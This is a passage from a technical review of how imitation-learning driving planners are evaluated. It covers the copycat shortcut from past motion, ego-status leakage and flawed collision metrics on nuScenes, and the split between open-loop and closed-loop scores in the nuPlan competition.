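|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 / 97 | 66 / 90 |
| Regular | 72 / 83 | 54 / 56 |
| Dense | 28 / 42 | 13 / 24 |

Success rates rose in every condition, but both collisions and stuck cars lower them, so some of the improvement may come from fewer collisions. Chance may also play a part, since Codevilla and colleagues estimate that retraining the same network with different random seeds can change its success rate in dense traffic by 38%. They still saw stuck cars after adding speed prediction and do not consider the problem solved.

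ChauffeurNet's imitation-only version, M0, may have got stuck behind slow cars for the same reason, but Waymo's researchers did not test this.

### Past motion and driving scores on nuPlan

By 2023, many planners still took the car's past path as an input, partly because their designs came from networks that predict the movements of other vehicles. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan to measure the effect of this input. They trained versions of one planner that received different information about the car itself. Every version received the map, the traffic lights and two seconds of other road users' movements, and planned eight seconds ahead.

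The open-loop score in the table below measures how closely the planned path matches the human's in ordinary scenes. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations and combine several aspects of driving, including obeying traffic rules, progress to the goal and similarity to human driving. In each pair, the first score is with replayed traffic and the second is with traffic that reacts to the car. The hard scenes are those in which a strong rule-based planner did worst. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

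| Information about the planner's own car | Open loop | Closed loop, ordinary scenes | Closed loop, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past path, processed like other vehicles' paths | 90.20 | 56.50 / 56.28 | 48.60 / 51.32 |
| Past path, processed separately | 90.28 | 61.02 / 59.85 | 51.98 / 49.34 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 / 79.38 | 68.44 / 63.14 |
| As above, plus speed | 86.42 | 81.32 / 75.75 | 68.15 / 62.51 |
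| As above, plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 / 74.51 | 68.67 / 54.91 |
| As above, plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 / 77.52 | 65.15 / 55.99 |
| Same inputs, with state dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 / 80.59 | 72.68 / 61.70 |

The two planners that received the car's past path as input had the best open-loop scores and the worst closed-loop scores. The planner that received only the car's position and heading had the worst open-loop score, but its closed-loop score in ordinary scenes was at least 19 points higher than theirs.

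Adding the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle to the planner's inputs raised the open-loop score by seven points but mostly lowered the closed-loop scores. In one left turn, Cheng and colleagues changed only the steering angle given to the planner, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees), and its plan left the road. The planner seems to have continued the turn implied by the steering angle, even though the map showed where the road went.

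Another of their experiments suggests that past motion prevents planners from learning to recover. The researchers added off-course examples to the training data, as Waymo had done, and also tried giving the planner a corrected target path. With both changes, the position-only planner's closed-loop score in ordinary scenes with replayed traffic rose from 71.86 to 81.35, while the score of a planner with the past path barely changed, from 65.84 to 65.14. The gap between the two planners therefore grew from about six points to about 16. Cheng and colleagues suspect that practice at recovering did little for the planner with the past path because its main fault was extrapolation.

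### What a planner loses without its history

A planner needs some information about the car's own motion. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres in a second, and a plan that starts from the wrong speed may be impossible to follow. In one example in *ChauffeurNet*, the researchers hid the car's past positions, and the network became very uncertain about how far ahead the next waypoint should be. Cheng and colleagues likewise describe their position-only planner as fundamentally ambiguous.

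Withholding history often did more harm than copying in the robot tasks. In five of the six tasks that Wen and colleagues tested, networks that received two observations earned more reward than networks that received one. The running robot's average reward was 820 with two observations and −38 with one. A single observation showed the positions of the joints but not their speeds, so the network had too little information to make the robot run.

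Hiding a car's past motion from its planner can also remove other information, depending partly on the form of the input. ChauffeurNet and the nuPlan planners receive other road users' movements separately from their own car's, so a researcher can hide one and keep the other. Camera video combines the two, so removing earlier frames to hide the car's own motion also hides whether the van ahead is slowing down or a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb.

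Dropout is a compromise that gives the network the information only some of the time during training. Cheng and colleagues randomly withheld speed, acceleration and steering angle during training, each with a probability of 75%, and supplied all three when the planner drove. Closed-loop scores were 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than for the same planner without dropout. Raising the dropout rate from 25% to 75% increased the closed-loop score with replayed traffic from 81.70 to 86.48 but lowered the open-loop score from 89.11 to 87.07.

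State dropout therefore recovered the driving quality of the position-only planner and kept most of the open-loop accuracy. It is less certain that the planner with dropout drives better than the position-only planner. It scored higher in three of the four closed-loop tests, but by less than 1.5 points in two of them, and the paper's two sets of scores for the planner with all inputs and no dropout differ by up to three points.

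Dropout worked less well in Wen and colleagues' robot tasks, where applying it to the earlier observation gave a lower reward than ordinary imitation in five of the six tasks. ChauffeurNet's experiments cannot show how much its version of dropout helped, because all five planners used it. M0 still often hit the parked car, so hiding the car's past motion half the time was not enough to make an imitation-only planner avoid obstacles.

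Wen and colleagues instead tried to remove only the part of the history that encourages copying. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the first network's internal features, and trained the first to make that prediction difficult. They also gave the second network the correct next action, so discarding information common to both actions would not make the previous one harder to predict. The first network needed that shared information to predict the next action.

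For the hopping robot, this raised the mean squared error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but the average reward rose from 293 to 683. The full method, which also limits how much information passes through the network, reached 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant with image inputs, which many driving planners use.

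### The same past with a different destination

Copying is hard to detect in ordinary test recordings because the car's past motion usually predicts what the human did next. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) kept the car's past motion but changed its destination. They used the lane map to add other places the car could have gone in 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, for example by turning left instead of continuing straight, which gave about 9,100 test cases.

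The researchers tested MTR, a network that had predicted vehicle movements very well on Waymo's data. Driving in closed loop, it reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the expanded set. Much of that drop is weak evidence of copying, because MTR does not receive the destination and so has no instruction to turn left when the route requires it. For a fairer comparison, they let the car follow whichever of MTR's six predicted paths ended nearest the destination. It then succeeded in 31% of cases and got stuck in 45%. Even this result isn't a clean measure of how much the planner copies, because some of the added destinations may be harder to reach.

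Zhou and colleagues then combined MTR's features with reinforcement learning. This planner learned by driving in simulation and, unlike the imitation planner, was given the destination. It reached the destination in 50% of cases and got stuck in only 1%. But it collided in 22% of cases, up from 16%, and left the road in 27%, up from 9%. The imitation planner may have collided less often partly because some of its cars had stopped moving.

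## A planner that sees nothing outside the car: the nuScenes benchmark

A car's past motion predicts human driving so well that a network can match leading planners on some tests without any information about the road. Early evidence came from *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019), in which researchers at Uber and the University of Toronto trained a four-layer network to predict the next three seconds of a human's driving from the car's past positions alone. They used it as a baseline for their planner, the Neural Motion Planner (NMP), which receives a detailed map and lidar scans (distance measurements made with lasers).

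NMP assigns a cost to every location around the car at each future moment. It then samples many paths that the car could physically follow and picks the one with the lowest cost. Training pushes the cost of the human driver's path below the cost of the sampled paths, by a wider margin for those that hit another vehicle or break a traffic rule.

The table gives results for planning three seconds ahead, on recordings from several North American cities. A plan counts as a collision if it overlaps another vehicle at any point in those three seconds.

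| Planner | Distance from human (m) | Collisions (%) | Touches solid yellow line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past positions only | 2.03 | 1.81 | 6.73 |
| Imitation with lidar, map and past positions | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
| Rule: follow the lane and the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
| Hand-written costs | 2.99 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| NMP | 2.35 | 0.78 | 2.99 |

The network that received only past positions stayed closer to the human's path than NMP did, but collided with other road users more than twice as often. An imitation network that also received lidar and a map had only about 5% less error and about 5% fewer collisions. Zeng and colleagues explain that these two baselines have the lowest errors because their training minimises that error directly.

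The two hand-designed planners had the largest errors and the most collisions, so a larger error did not make a planner safer. NMP's advantage came largely from its explicit penalty. When the researchers removed the extra margin for rule-breaking paths, its collision rate rose from 0.78% to 1.40%, about two-thirds of the way to the imitation network's rate.

### A perception dataset becomes a planning test

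Most later research of this kind used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has annotations every half second. Its designers made it for perception tasks such as detecting objects. *NAVSIM* points out that they therefore looked for visual variety and good labels, not difficult driving decisions.

nuScenes appealed to researchers working on end-to-end planners, which go from camera images to a planned path within one trainable system. Such planners need realistic images, and simulated ones differ noticeably from what a real camera records. Three well-known systems, ST-P3, UniAD and VAD, all reported open-loop results on nuScenes. The planner proposes six positions over the next three seconds, and researchers grade them by L2 error and by how often the plan overlaps another road user.

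The dataset came without an official planning metric, so research groups wrote their own code, and the results did not always match. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that ST-P3 and VAD calculate both measures differently from UniAD. ST-P3's code also had a bug. Near the end of a recording, where the human's next three seconds are missing, it used positions from a different scene.

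### Matching the leading planners without cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested how well a planner could do on nuScenes without perceiving anything outside the car. Their network, AD-MLP, receives 21 numbers that encode four of the car's past positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. It has three layers and about 283,000 weights, and they trained it on a single graphics processor.

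AD-MLP had an average error of 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues calculate that the gap is only two or three of 4,819 test samples. They also list UniAD with an error of 1.03 m and a collision rate of 0.31%, though differences in code make that comparison unreliable. They call their network "an impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world.

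One of AD-MLP's inputs, the command, is derived from the human's future path, which is what the planner has to predict. The command is "left" if the car moves more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds. Deriving the command this way was common practice on nuScenes, so other planners had the same help. Adding the command reduced AD-MLP's error from 0.35 to 0.29 m.

AD-MLP used the human driver's recorded past path as an input. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, thought this might be a further leak of information about the correct answer. They also questioned its use because a human, not the planner, had produced the path. They therefore built Ego-MLP, which receives only ego status (the car's speed, acceleration and turning information) and the command.

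Li and colleagues then graded all the planners with the same code. They also built BEV-Planner, a simple camera planner that combines the images into a top-down representation and predicts a path from it. They trained it only to minimize the distance between its path and the human's, with no labels for vehicles or lanes. The table averages results at one, two and three seconds. The last column gives the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, a measure they added.

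| Planner | Uses ego status? | L2 (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | In perception | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | In perception and planning | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | In perception | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | In perception and planning | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| BEV-Planner | No | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |
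| BEV-Planner++ | In perception and planning | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| Ego-MLP | Only input besides the command | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at current speed | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

UniAD and VAD came close to Ego-MLP only when their planning modules received ego status too. Without it, VAD had a larger error than a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed, and collided about as often. VAD had to estimate the car's speed from camera images, while the rule received it directly.

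The middle rows for UniAD and VAD show how easy it is to overlook this input. Both systems build their top-down view with BEVFormer, which takes in ego status. Removing ego status from BEVFormer on its own barely lowers a standard detection score, from 41.6 to 41.3. But when BEVFormer is part of a planner, ego status cuts UniAD's error from 1.03 to 0.66 m. A researcher who withheld ego status only from the planning part could therefore wrongly conclude that the planner relied on its cameras.

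The shortcut works because most of the data is uneventful. According to Li and colleagues, 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues also tested how much VAD used its cameras. They gave the released version, which receives ego status, either altered images or a false speed.

| Change to the input | L2 (m) | Collisions (%) | Object-detection score |
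|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 |
| Simulated snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 36.1 |
| Simulated glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 41.7 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose by only 9 cm. Halving the reported speed while leaving the images intact raised the error more than eightfold. When the researchers blanked the images for the version of VAD without ego status, its error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 m, so VAD can use its cameras when it has no easier source of information.

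Li and colleagues say that blank images left planning largely unaffected, which is more accurate for the L2 error than for the collision rate. Three seconds ahead, the collision rate rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 test samples. The cameras had evidently prevented some collisions. But a change in 28 samples is easy to miss in an average, and the simulated snow and glare lowered the collision rate slightly.

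### Why the collision rate missed the problem

The collision rate failed to expose planners that cannot detect obstacles, partly because of faults in how it was calculated. The usual code drew other road users on a grid of 0.5 m squares, which made them larger than they were. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2% of the human drivers' paths overlapped an obstacle on this grid, although none of the drivers had hit anything. With 0.6 m squares, the figure rose to 3%. These errors are larger than the differences between planners, which are a few tenths of a percentage point.

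The usual formula also averaged collisions over the six positions in a plan, so a plan that hit a car only at the last position counted as one-sixth of a collision. The code assumed that the self-driving car kept facing the same way throughout, so in turns it missed some collisions and counted others that didn't happen.

Li and colleagues corrected all these errors before producing their results. They used squares of 0.1 m, estimated the car's heading from its path and counted a plan as a collision if it hit anything at any moment. Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras, still collided about as rarely as UniAD and VAD did with full ego status, so the corrections were not enough to distinguish it from the planners with cameras.

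The remaining causes are open-loop testing and the scenes themselves. In open-loop testing, other road users repeat their recorded movements, which left space for the human driver's car. A plan that continues the human driver's motion for three seconds will usually stay within that space.

A planner that sees nothing outside the car may avoid a collision in the benchmark even when there is an obstacle in the road. Suppose a human drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary van, starts braking 35 m away and slows at a steady 1.5 m/s². A network that uses the copycat shortcut and continues the car's current motion gets a perfect collision score. Before the braking starts, its three-second plans cover 30 m and end short of the van. Afterwards, its input includes the car's deceleration, and continuing that deceleration stops the car after about 33 m, still short of the van. If the network were driving,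 there would be no human braking for it to copy, and it would hit the van.

The planner's blindness shows more clearly when the human reacts late. If the human starts braking only 20 m from the van, a plan the planner made just before that moment runs into the van. Recordings of careful drivers contain few such moments, so the collision rates of such different planners can depend on a handful of samples.

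### What the road-edge measure changed

Li and colleagues calculated the road-edge rate by drawing the road boundaries on the same fine grid and checking whether each plan crossed them. UniAD now had the lowest rate. Ego-MLP, which had tied for the lowest L2 error, left the road almost twice as often as UniAD with full ego status. The rule of driving straight on did far worse than everything else, as expected on roads that bend.

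BEV-Planner did worse than Ego-MLP on this measure despite having cameras, apparently because it had no training on maps. The researchers therefore also trained it to identify lanes and road edges. Its road-edge rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but both standard measures got worse, with L2 error rising from 0.55 to 0.96 m and collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%.

With the map task, BEV-Planner's collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns make up only 13% of the test samples, so the average collision rate rose. The L2 error rose even in turns, from 0.81 to 0.89 m, although the planner collided less often there.

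The collision rate can mislead when a planner optimises for it. UniAD's final processing step, which is on by default, adjusts the planned path to keep it away from other road users. This reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. In one example, the adjusted path avoids possible danger from the opposite lane by heading for the edge of the road. The optimiser has no information about the road's boundaries, and neither standard measure penalises crossing them.

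The road-edge rate has the same kind of weakness. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed to zero, it planned to stand almost still. Its road-edge rate was 1.23%, lower than that of any planner in their comparison, but its collision rate was 7.98%. Cars can also legitimately cross some of the marked boundaries, and human drivers sometimes do.

### Harder tests

Copying the car's motion is much less useful on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. *iPad* (2025) describes each route as about 150 m long and including a safety-critical situation. On the Bench2Drive leaderboard, AD-MLP has a Driving Score of 18.05. Its success rate, the share of routes completed without any infractions, is 0%.

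Wang and colleagues report that UniAD does better, with a Driving Score of 45.81 and a success rate of 16.36%. Its score of 37.72, mentioned earlier, is lower because those rules also deduct points for driving slowly. The difference barely showed on nuScenes but is large here, although UniAD still fails five out of six routes.

Some of those failures come from choosing the wrong speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that scores possible speeds by whether they would lead to collisions or traffic violations, instead of imitating a demonstrator's speed. Adding it to UniAD raised the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios by 46.7 percentage points.

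On Bench2Drive's recordings, AD-MLP does badly even on displacement error (L2). Wizwand's *Open-loop Planning on Bench2Drive (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists an average error of 3.64 m for AD-MLP and 0.73 m for UniAD. Much of the trouble on nuScenes therefore came from its easy scenes, not just from L2. But L2 is still a poor measure of driving ability on harder scenes, because UniAD has the lowest error on that list and is not the best driver.

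In the recordings NAVSIM draws on, a rule that keeps the car's speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100, not far below the human drivers' 91. To remove easy scenes, NAVSIM's designers discarded every scene in which this rule scored above 80. On the remaining test scenes, the rule averages 20.6.

The next table compares it with a network that receives only ego status and a direction command, and with TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar. Unlike on nuScenes, the direction command comes from the lane map, so it does not reveal the human's path. The total score is PDMS, which can drop to zero for a scene if the car collides or leaves the road.

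| Planner | No at-fault collision | On road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Ego status only | 93.0 | 77.3 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Planners that use only ego status are no longer competitive. TransFuser also depends on ego status much less than VAD did on nuScenes, since its PDMS falls by only about 2 points without speed and acceleration.

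Yet the ego-status network, which cannot detect other vehicles, scores 93.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. It trails TransFuser by less than 5 points on that measure and by more than 15 on staying on the road. Its PDMS is 29 points below that of human drivers, and avoiding every at-fault collision would raise it by at most 7 points if nothing else changed. Most of its lost points therefore come from failures to follow the road and make progress. NAVSIM's filter favours scenes where the road turns, because a car that holds its heading fails there.

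The constant-speed rule scores only 68.0 on the measure where the ego-status network scores 93.0, so other road users are often in the way of a car that carries on at the same speed. The network avoids most of them because it receives the car's acceleration and intended direction. For example, if the human driver has already begun to slow down for a queue, the acceleration shows it. The benchmark also leaves some collisions unpenalized, including those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

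Obstacles decide so few scenes that better planners are hard to tell apart on this measure. The eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the planners' Driving Scores on Bench2Drive, compared with 0.83 for their progress scores.

### Whether researchers still report nuScenes error

Researchers still publish L2 results on nuScenes, though they now give them less weight. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of planners trained further after the initial stage, includes a table of such results but recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, not as final evidence of driving quality.

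Papers also report displacement error on newer benchmarks. *iPad* and *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) both list L2 on Bench2Drive beside their closed-loop results. The second paper's planner still receives ego status, but with 50% dropout on each of its four ego-status inputs.

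## The nuPlan competition: matching humans and driving well came apart

nuScenes has no way to let a planner drive, so researchers could only grade its plans. With nuPlan, they can grade the same planner in the same scenes on both how closely it matches the human and how well it drives in simulation. A 2023 competition ranked entries by an average of the two scores. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues describe the winning entry in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They also report that planners that scored well on matching humans tended to drive badly, and conclude that the two tasks are misaligned.

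### One open-loop score and two closed-loop scores

In each 15-second nuPlan scenario, the planner uses a detailed map, a route and the positions of nearby road users to plan eight seconds ahead. The positions come from careful offline processing of the recordings, so perception errors have almost no effect.

In open loop, nuPlan compares each plan with the human's path at one-second intervals, over the first three, five and eight seconds. It calculates four errors, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*: average and final displacement error (ADE and FDE), and the average and final error in heading (AHE and FHE). Each error $e$ becomes a score $s=\max(0,\,1-e/e_{\max})$, where $e_{\max}$ is 8 m for distances and 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) for headings. The open-loop score is

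$$\text{no-miss}\times\frac{s_{\mathrm{ADE}}+s_{\mathrm{FDE}}+2s_{\mathrm{AHE}}+2s_{\mathrm{FHE}}}{6}$$

The no-miss term is 0 if more than 30% of the plans in a scenario stray too far from the human's path (for example, by more than 8 m within five seconds) and 1 otherwise. Distance errors of 2 m and 4 m with heading errors of 0.08 and 0.16 radians give a score of 0.775, or 77.5 on nuPlan's scale of 0 to 100. Like displacement error alone, this score doesn't depend on the road or anyone else on it.

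The closed-loop score has the same form as PDMS, with more terms:

$$\text{no-collision}\times\text{on-road}\times\text{direction}\times\text{moving}\times\frac{5\times\text{time-to-collision}+5\times\text{progress}+4\times\text{speed limit}+2\times\text{comfort}}{16}$$

The direction term drops to 0.5 if the car drives more than 2 m against traffic, and to 0 after 6 m. The moving term is 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the distance the human covered. The score uses the human's drive only to measure the car's progress.

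nuPlan calculates this score once with replayed (non-reactive) traffic and once with reactive traffic, in which a simple rule controls the other vehicles while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

### Two simple planners

The rule that controls the reactive traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is more than twenty years old and can also serve as a planner. It follows the centreline of a lane along the route and sets the car's acceleration with

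$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $a$ the maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ is 4. The desired gap $s^*$ grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in. With Dauner and colleagues' settings and a target speed of 15 m/s, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at about 0.5 m/s² when it is 40 m behind a stationary van. At the same speed but 20 m away, it would brake at 4.2 m/s². IDM brakes in response to the van, so it doesn't rely on the shortcut of continuing an earlier deceleration.

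Dauner and colleagues compared IDM with PDM-Open, a small network that they trained by imitation. PDM-Open receives the car's motion over the past two seconds and the next 120 m of the lane centreline, but no information about other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights. The researchers also trained versions without the centreline, without the past motion, and without either.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive |
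|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, maximum acceleration 1.0 m/s² | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| IDM, maximum acceleration 0.1 m/s² | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| PDM-Open, current motion only | 69 | 51 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, with past motion | 72 | 38 | 34 |
| PDM-Open, with centreline | 85 | 54 | 53 |
| PDM-Open, with both | 86 | 54 | 50 |

Giving PDM-Open the car's past motion without the centreline raised its open-loop score by 3 points and lowered its closed-loop scores by 13 and 16, as one would expect from the copycat problem. Adding the centreline improved the match with the human far more, but did little to improve its driving. On nuScenes, a network could match humans for three seconds without information about the road, but over eight seconds the bends in the road matter more.

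IDM has a similar trade-off, although it isn't trained on recordings. Limiting it to very gentle acceleration raised its open-loop score by 10 points but lowered its score in reactive traffic by 23. Perhaps a plan that hardly changes speed is a safer guess at what the human did.

In one scene that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, IDM takes a different lane from the human and drives along it without trouble, so it scores low in open loop and high in closed loop. PDM-Open plans to use the human's lane, but when it controls the car, its own small errors become part of its input after half a second, and the car eventually leaves the road.

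### Rule-based and learned planners compared

Dauner and colleagues then extended IDM into PDM-Closed, the planner that NAVSIM later used to measure progress. PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate 15 plans, combining five target speeds with three positions (the centreline and 1 m to either side). It assumes other road users will keep their current speed and direction, and simulates each plan for four seconds. It then chooses the plan with the best score for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

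The next table compares these planners with three learned ones on 1,118 scenarios. It also includes a hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned network, and a replay of the human's recorded path.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
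| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learned | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Human path, replayed | Recording | 100 | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it could not detect other vehicles. Both rule-based planners drove better than every learned planner, but their trajectories matched the human driver's least closely. Among the four learned planners, PlanCNN drove best and had the lowest open-loop score. Dauner and colleagues suggest that it may have driven better because it receives no information about the car's own motion.

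The six planners other than the hybrid have a rank correlation of −0.77 between their open-loop scores and their scores in reactive traffic. Much of this comes from the difference between rule-based and learned planners. Among the four learned planners, the correlation is −0.4, which is weak evidence with so few planners.

PDM-Closed leads partly because it chooses plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score and simulates them with a copy of nuPlan's controller. Its score of 92 is weak evidence of how it would do by another standard. IDM lacks this advantage and still beat PlanCNN, though only by 3 to 5 points. Karnchanachari and colleagues, who organised the benchmark, caution that IDM may benefit unfairly in reactive traffic because the other vehicles follow the same rule, but this can't explain its lead in non-reactive traffic.

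These results also do not show that rule-based planners are better on real roads. PDM-Closed relies on accurate maps and nearly perfect perception, and it never changes lanes. The human's path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, probably because a replay cannot respond when other vehicles behave differently than in the recording.

### Why the hybrid won

The competition ranked entries by the average of the three scores. PDM-Closed's average is about 76, and Urban Driver, an imitation baseline that the organisers supplied, scored 75 in the competition. PDM-Closed was the best driver, but it would have barely beaten that baseline because its plans did not resemble the human's.

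Dauner and colleagues solved this by taking advantage of a detail in the simulator. A plan covers eight seconds, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two when it steers the car. PDM-Hybrid therefore leaves PDM-Closed's first two seconds alone and uses a network to move the later waypoints closer to where a human would probably go:

$$w^{t}_{\text{Hybrid}}=w^{t}_{\text{Closed}}+\mathbb{1}[t>C]\,\phi^{t}$$

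Here $w^t$ is the waypoint at time $t$, $\phi^t$ is the network's correction, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t>C]$ switches the correction on only after $C$ seconds. The researchers tried four values of $C$.

| Corrections begin after | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 87 | 58 |
| 2 s | 84 | 92 |
| 2.5 s | 84 | 92 |
| 3 s | 72 | 92 |

When the network could correct the whole plan, the hybrid drove about as badly as PDM-Open. When it could correct only the part of the plan after two seconds, the hybrid's closed-loop score matched PDM-Closed's because the car carried out the same manoeuvres, but its open-loop score was twice as high.

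An early version of the hybrid, which used GC-PGP for the corrections, won the competition with an average score of 90, ahead of 24 other teams. It scored 93 in both closed-loop evaluations and 83 in the open-loop one. The third-place team scored higher in open loop (88) but lower in closed loop (82 and 85).

This is a clear example of causal Goodhart. The researchers raised the proxy without affecting the goal, since the corrected waypoints are never used for steering. They say openly that the hybrid does not improve driving. They recommend comparing planned and human trajectories only over the first two seconds or so, and advise against using open-loop metrics as the main measure of a planner.

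### Steering errors in CARLA

Researchers had found a weak link between prediction error and driving performance several years before the nuPlan competition. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained camera-based networks in the CARLA simulator, varying their depth, training data and other settings. They then compared the networks' errors on recordings with their success at reaching destinations. The networks predicted only the steering angle, while the software expert that had produced the training data supplied the throttle and brake values.

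Two networks with the same prediction error could differ greatly in how well they drove. The link between prediction error and driving quality was weakest under the most common test conditions, which used a single forward-facing camera and recordings of an expert driving well. It was stronger when the test images came from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. Such images probably resemble what a car sees after it has turned away from its lane, so they test recovery, as ChauffeurNet's altered recordings do.

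Averaging also hides whether errors cancel out. Suppose one network alternates between steering 2 degrees too far left and 2 degrees too far right, while another always steers 2 degrees too far left. Their average absolute errors are equal, but the first car wobbles within its lane and the second leaves it. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tested a measure that adds up the errors over time, weighted by speed, before taking the absolute value. Another measure reduces steering to left, straight or right and counts wrong choices, and a third counts only errors above a set fraction of the expert's steering angle. Some of the alternatives they proposed had a correlation with driving quality over 60% higher than that of squared error.

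These improvements did not carry over well to harder tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared offline measures with CARLA's Driving Score, which also counts infractions. The left-straight-right measure had a correlation of only 0.22, and the measure based on a fraction of the steering angle had 0.56. Final displacement error did better than both, so distance from the human has some predictive value. The paper's proposed new measure, UWE, had the highest correlation of those tested, at 0.69.

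### Closer to the human in the episodes that ended in collisions

In September 2026, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues reported in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* that one planner's plans were typically closer to the human's path in episodes with a collision than in episodes that the car completed. The planner, VaVAM, builds on a network trained to generate driving video. The researchers tested it and other planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs realistic camera views from real recordings. In the scenes from nuScenes, the median distance between VaVAM's plans and the human's path was 1.2 m in episodes with a collision and 2.0 m in completed episodes.

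Zhang and colleagues pooled all the episodes and do not report a comparison within the same scene, so differences between the scenes could explain the whole result. They also do not report a test of statistical significance. The result therefore does not show that staying close to the human's path made VaVAM crash.

Speed is one such difference. If a planner is half a second behind the human, it is 5 m behind at 10 m/s but only 1 m behind at 2 m/s. Distances therefore tend to be smaller on slow, crowded streets, where collisions may also be more common. Suppose the typical distance is 1.0 m in completed episodes and 1.2 m in collisions on crowded streets, and 2.0 m and 2.4 m on open roads. Closer plans are then safer on both kinds of road. But if nearly all the collisions happen on crowded streets and nearly all the completed episodes are on open roads, the pooled medians will be 1.2 m for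 collisions and 2.0 m for completed episodes, as in HUGSIM.

HUGSIM's difficulty levels could have a similar effect. Its two hardest levels include aggressive drivers who may try to hit the planner's car, and they can succeed however closely it follows the human's path. Episode length may matter too, because if a collision ends an episode early, the car has had less time to drift from the human's path. A fairer test would run VaVAM repeatedly in each scene and compare its collisions with its successes within that scene. This should be feasible because VaVAM generates its plans partly at random.

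In this set of episodes, a low displacement error did not indicate safety. A team that used displacement error to identify the dangerous episodes would have picked the wrong ones.

### Changing the plan by a few centimetres

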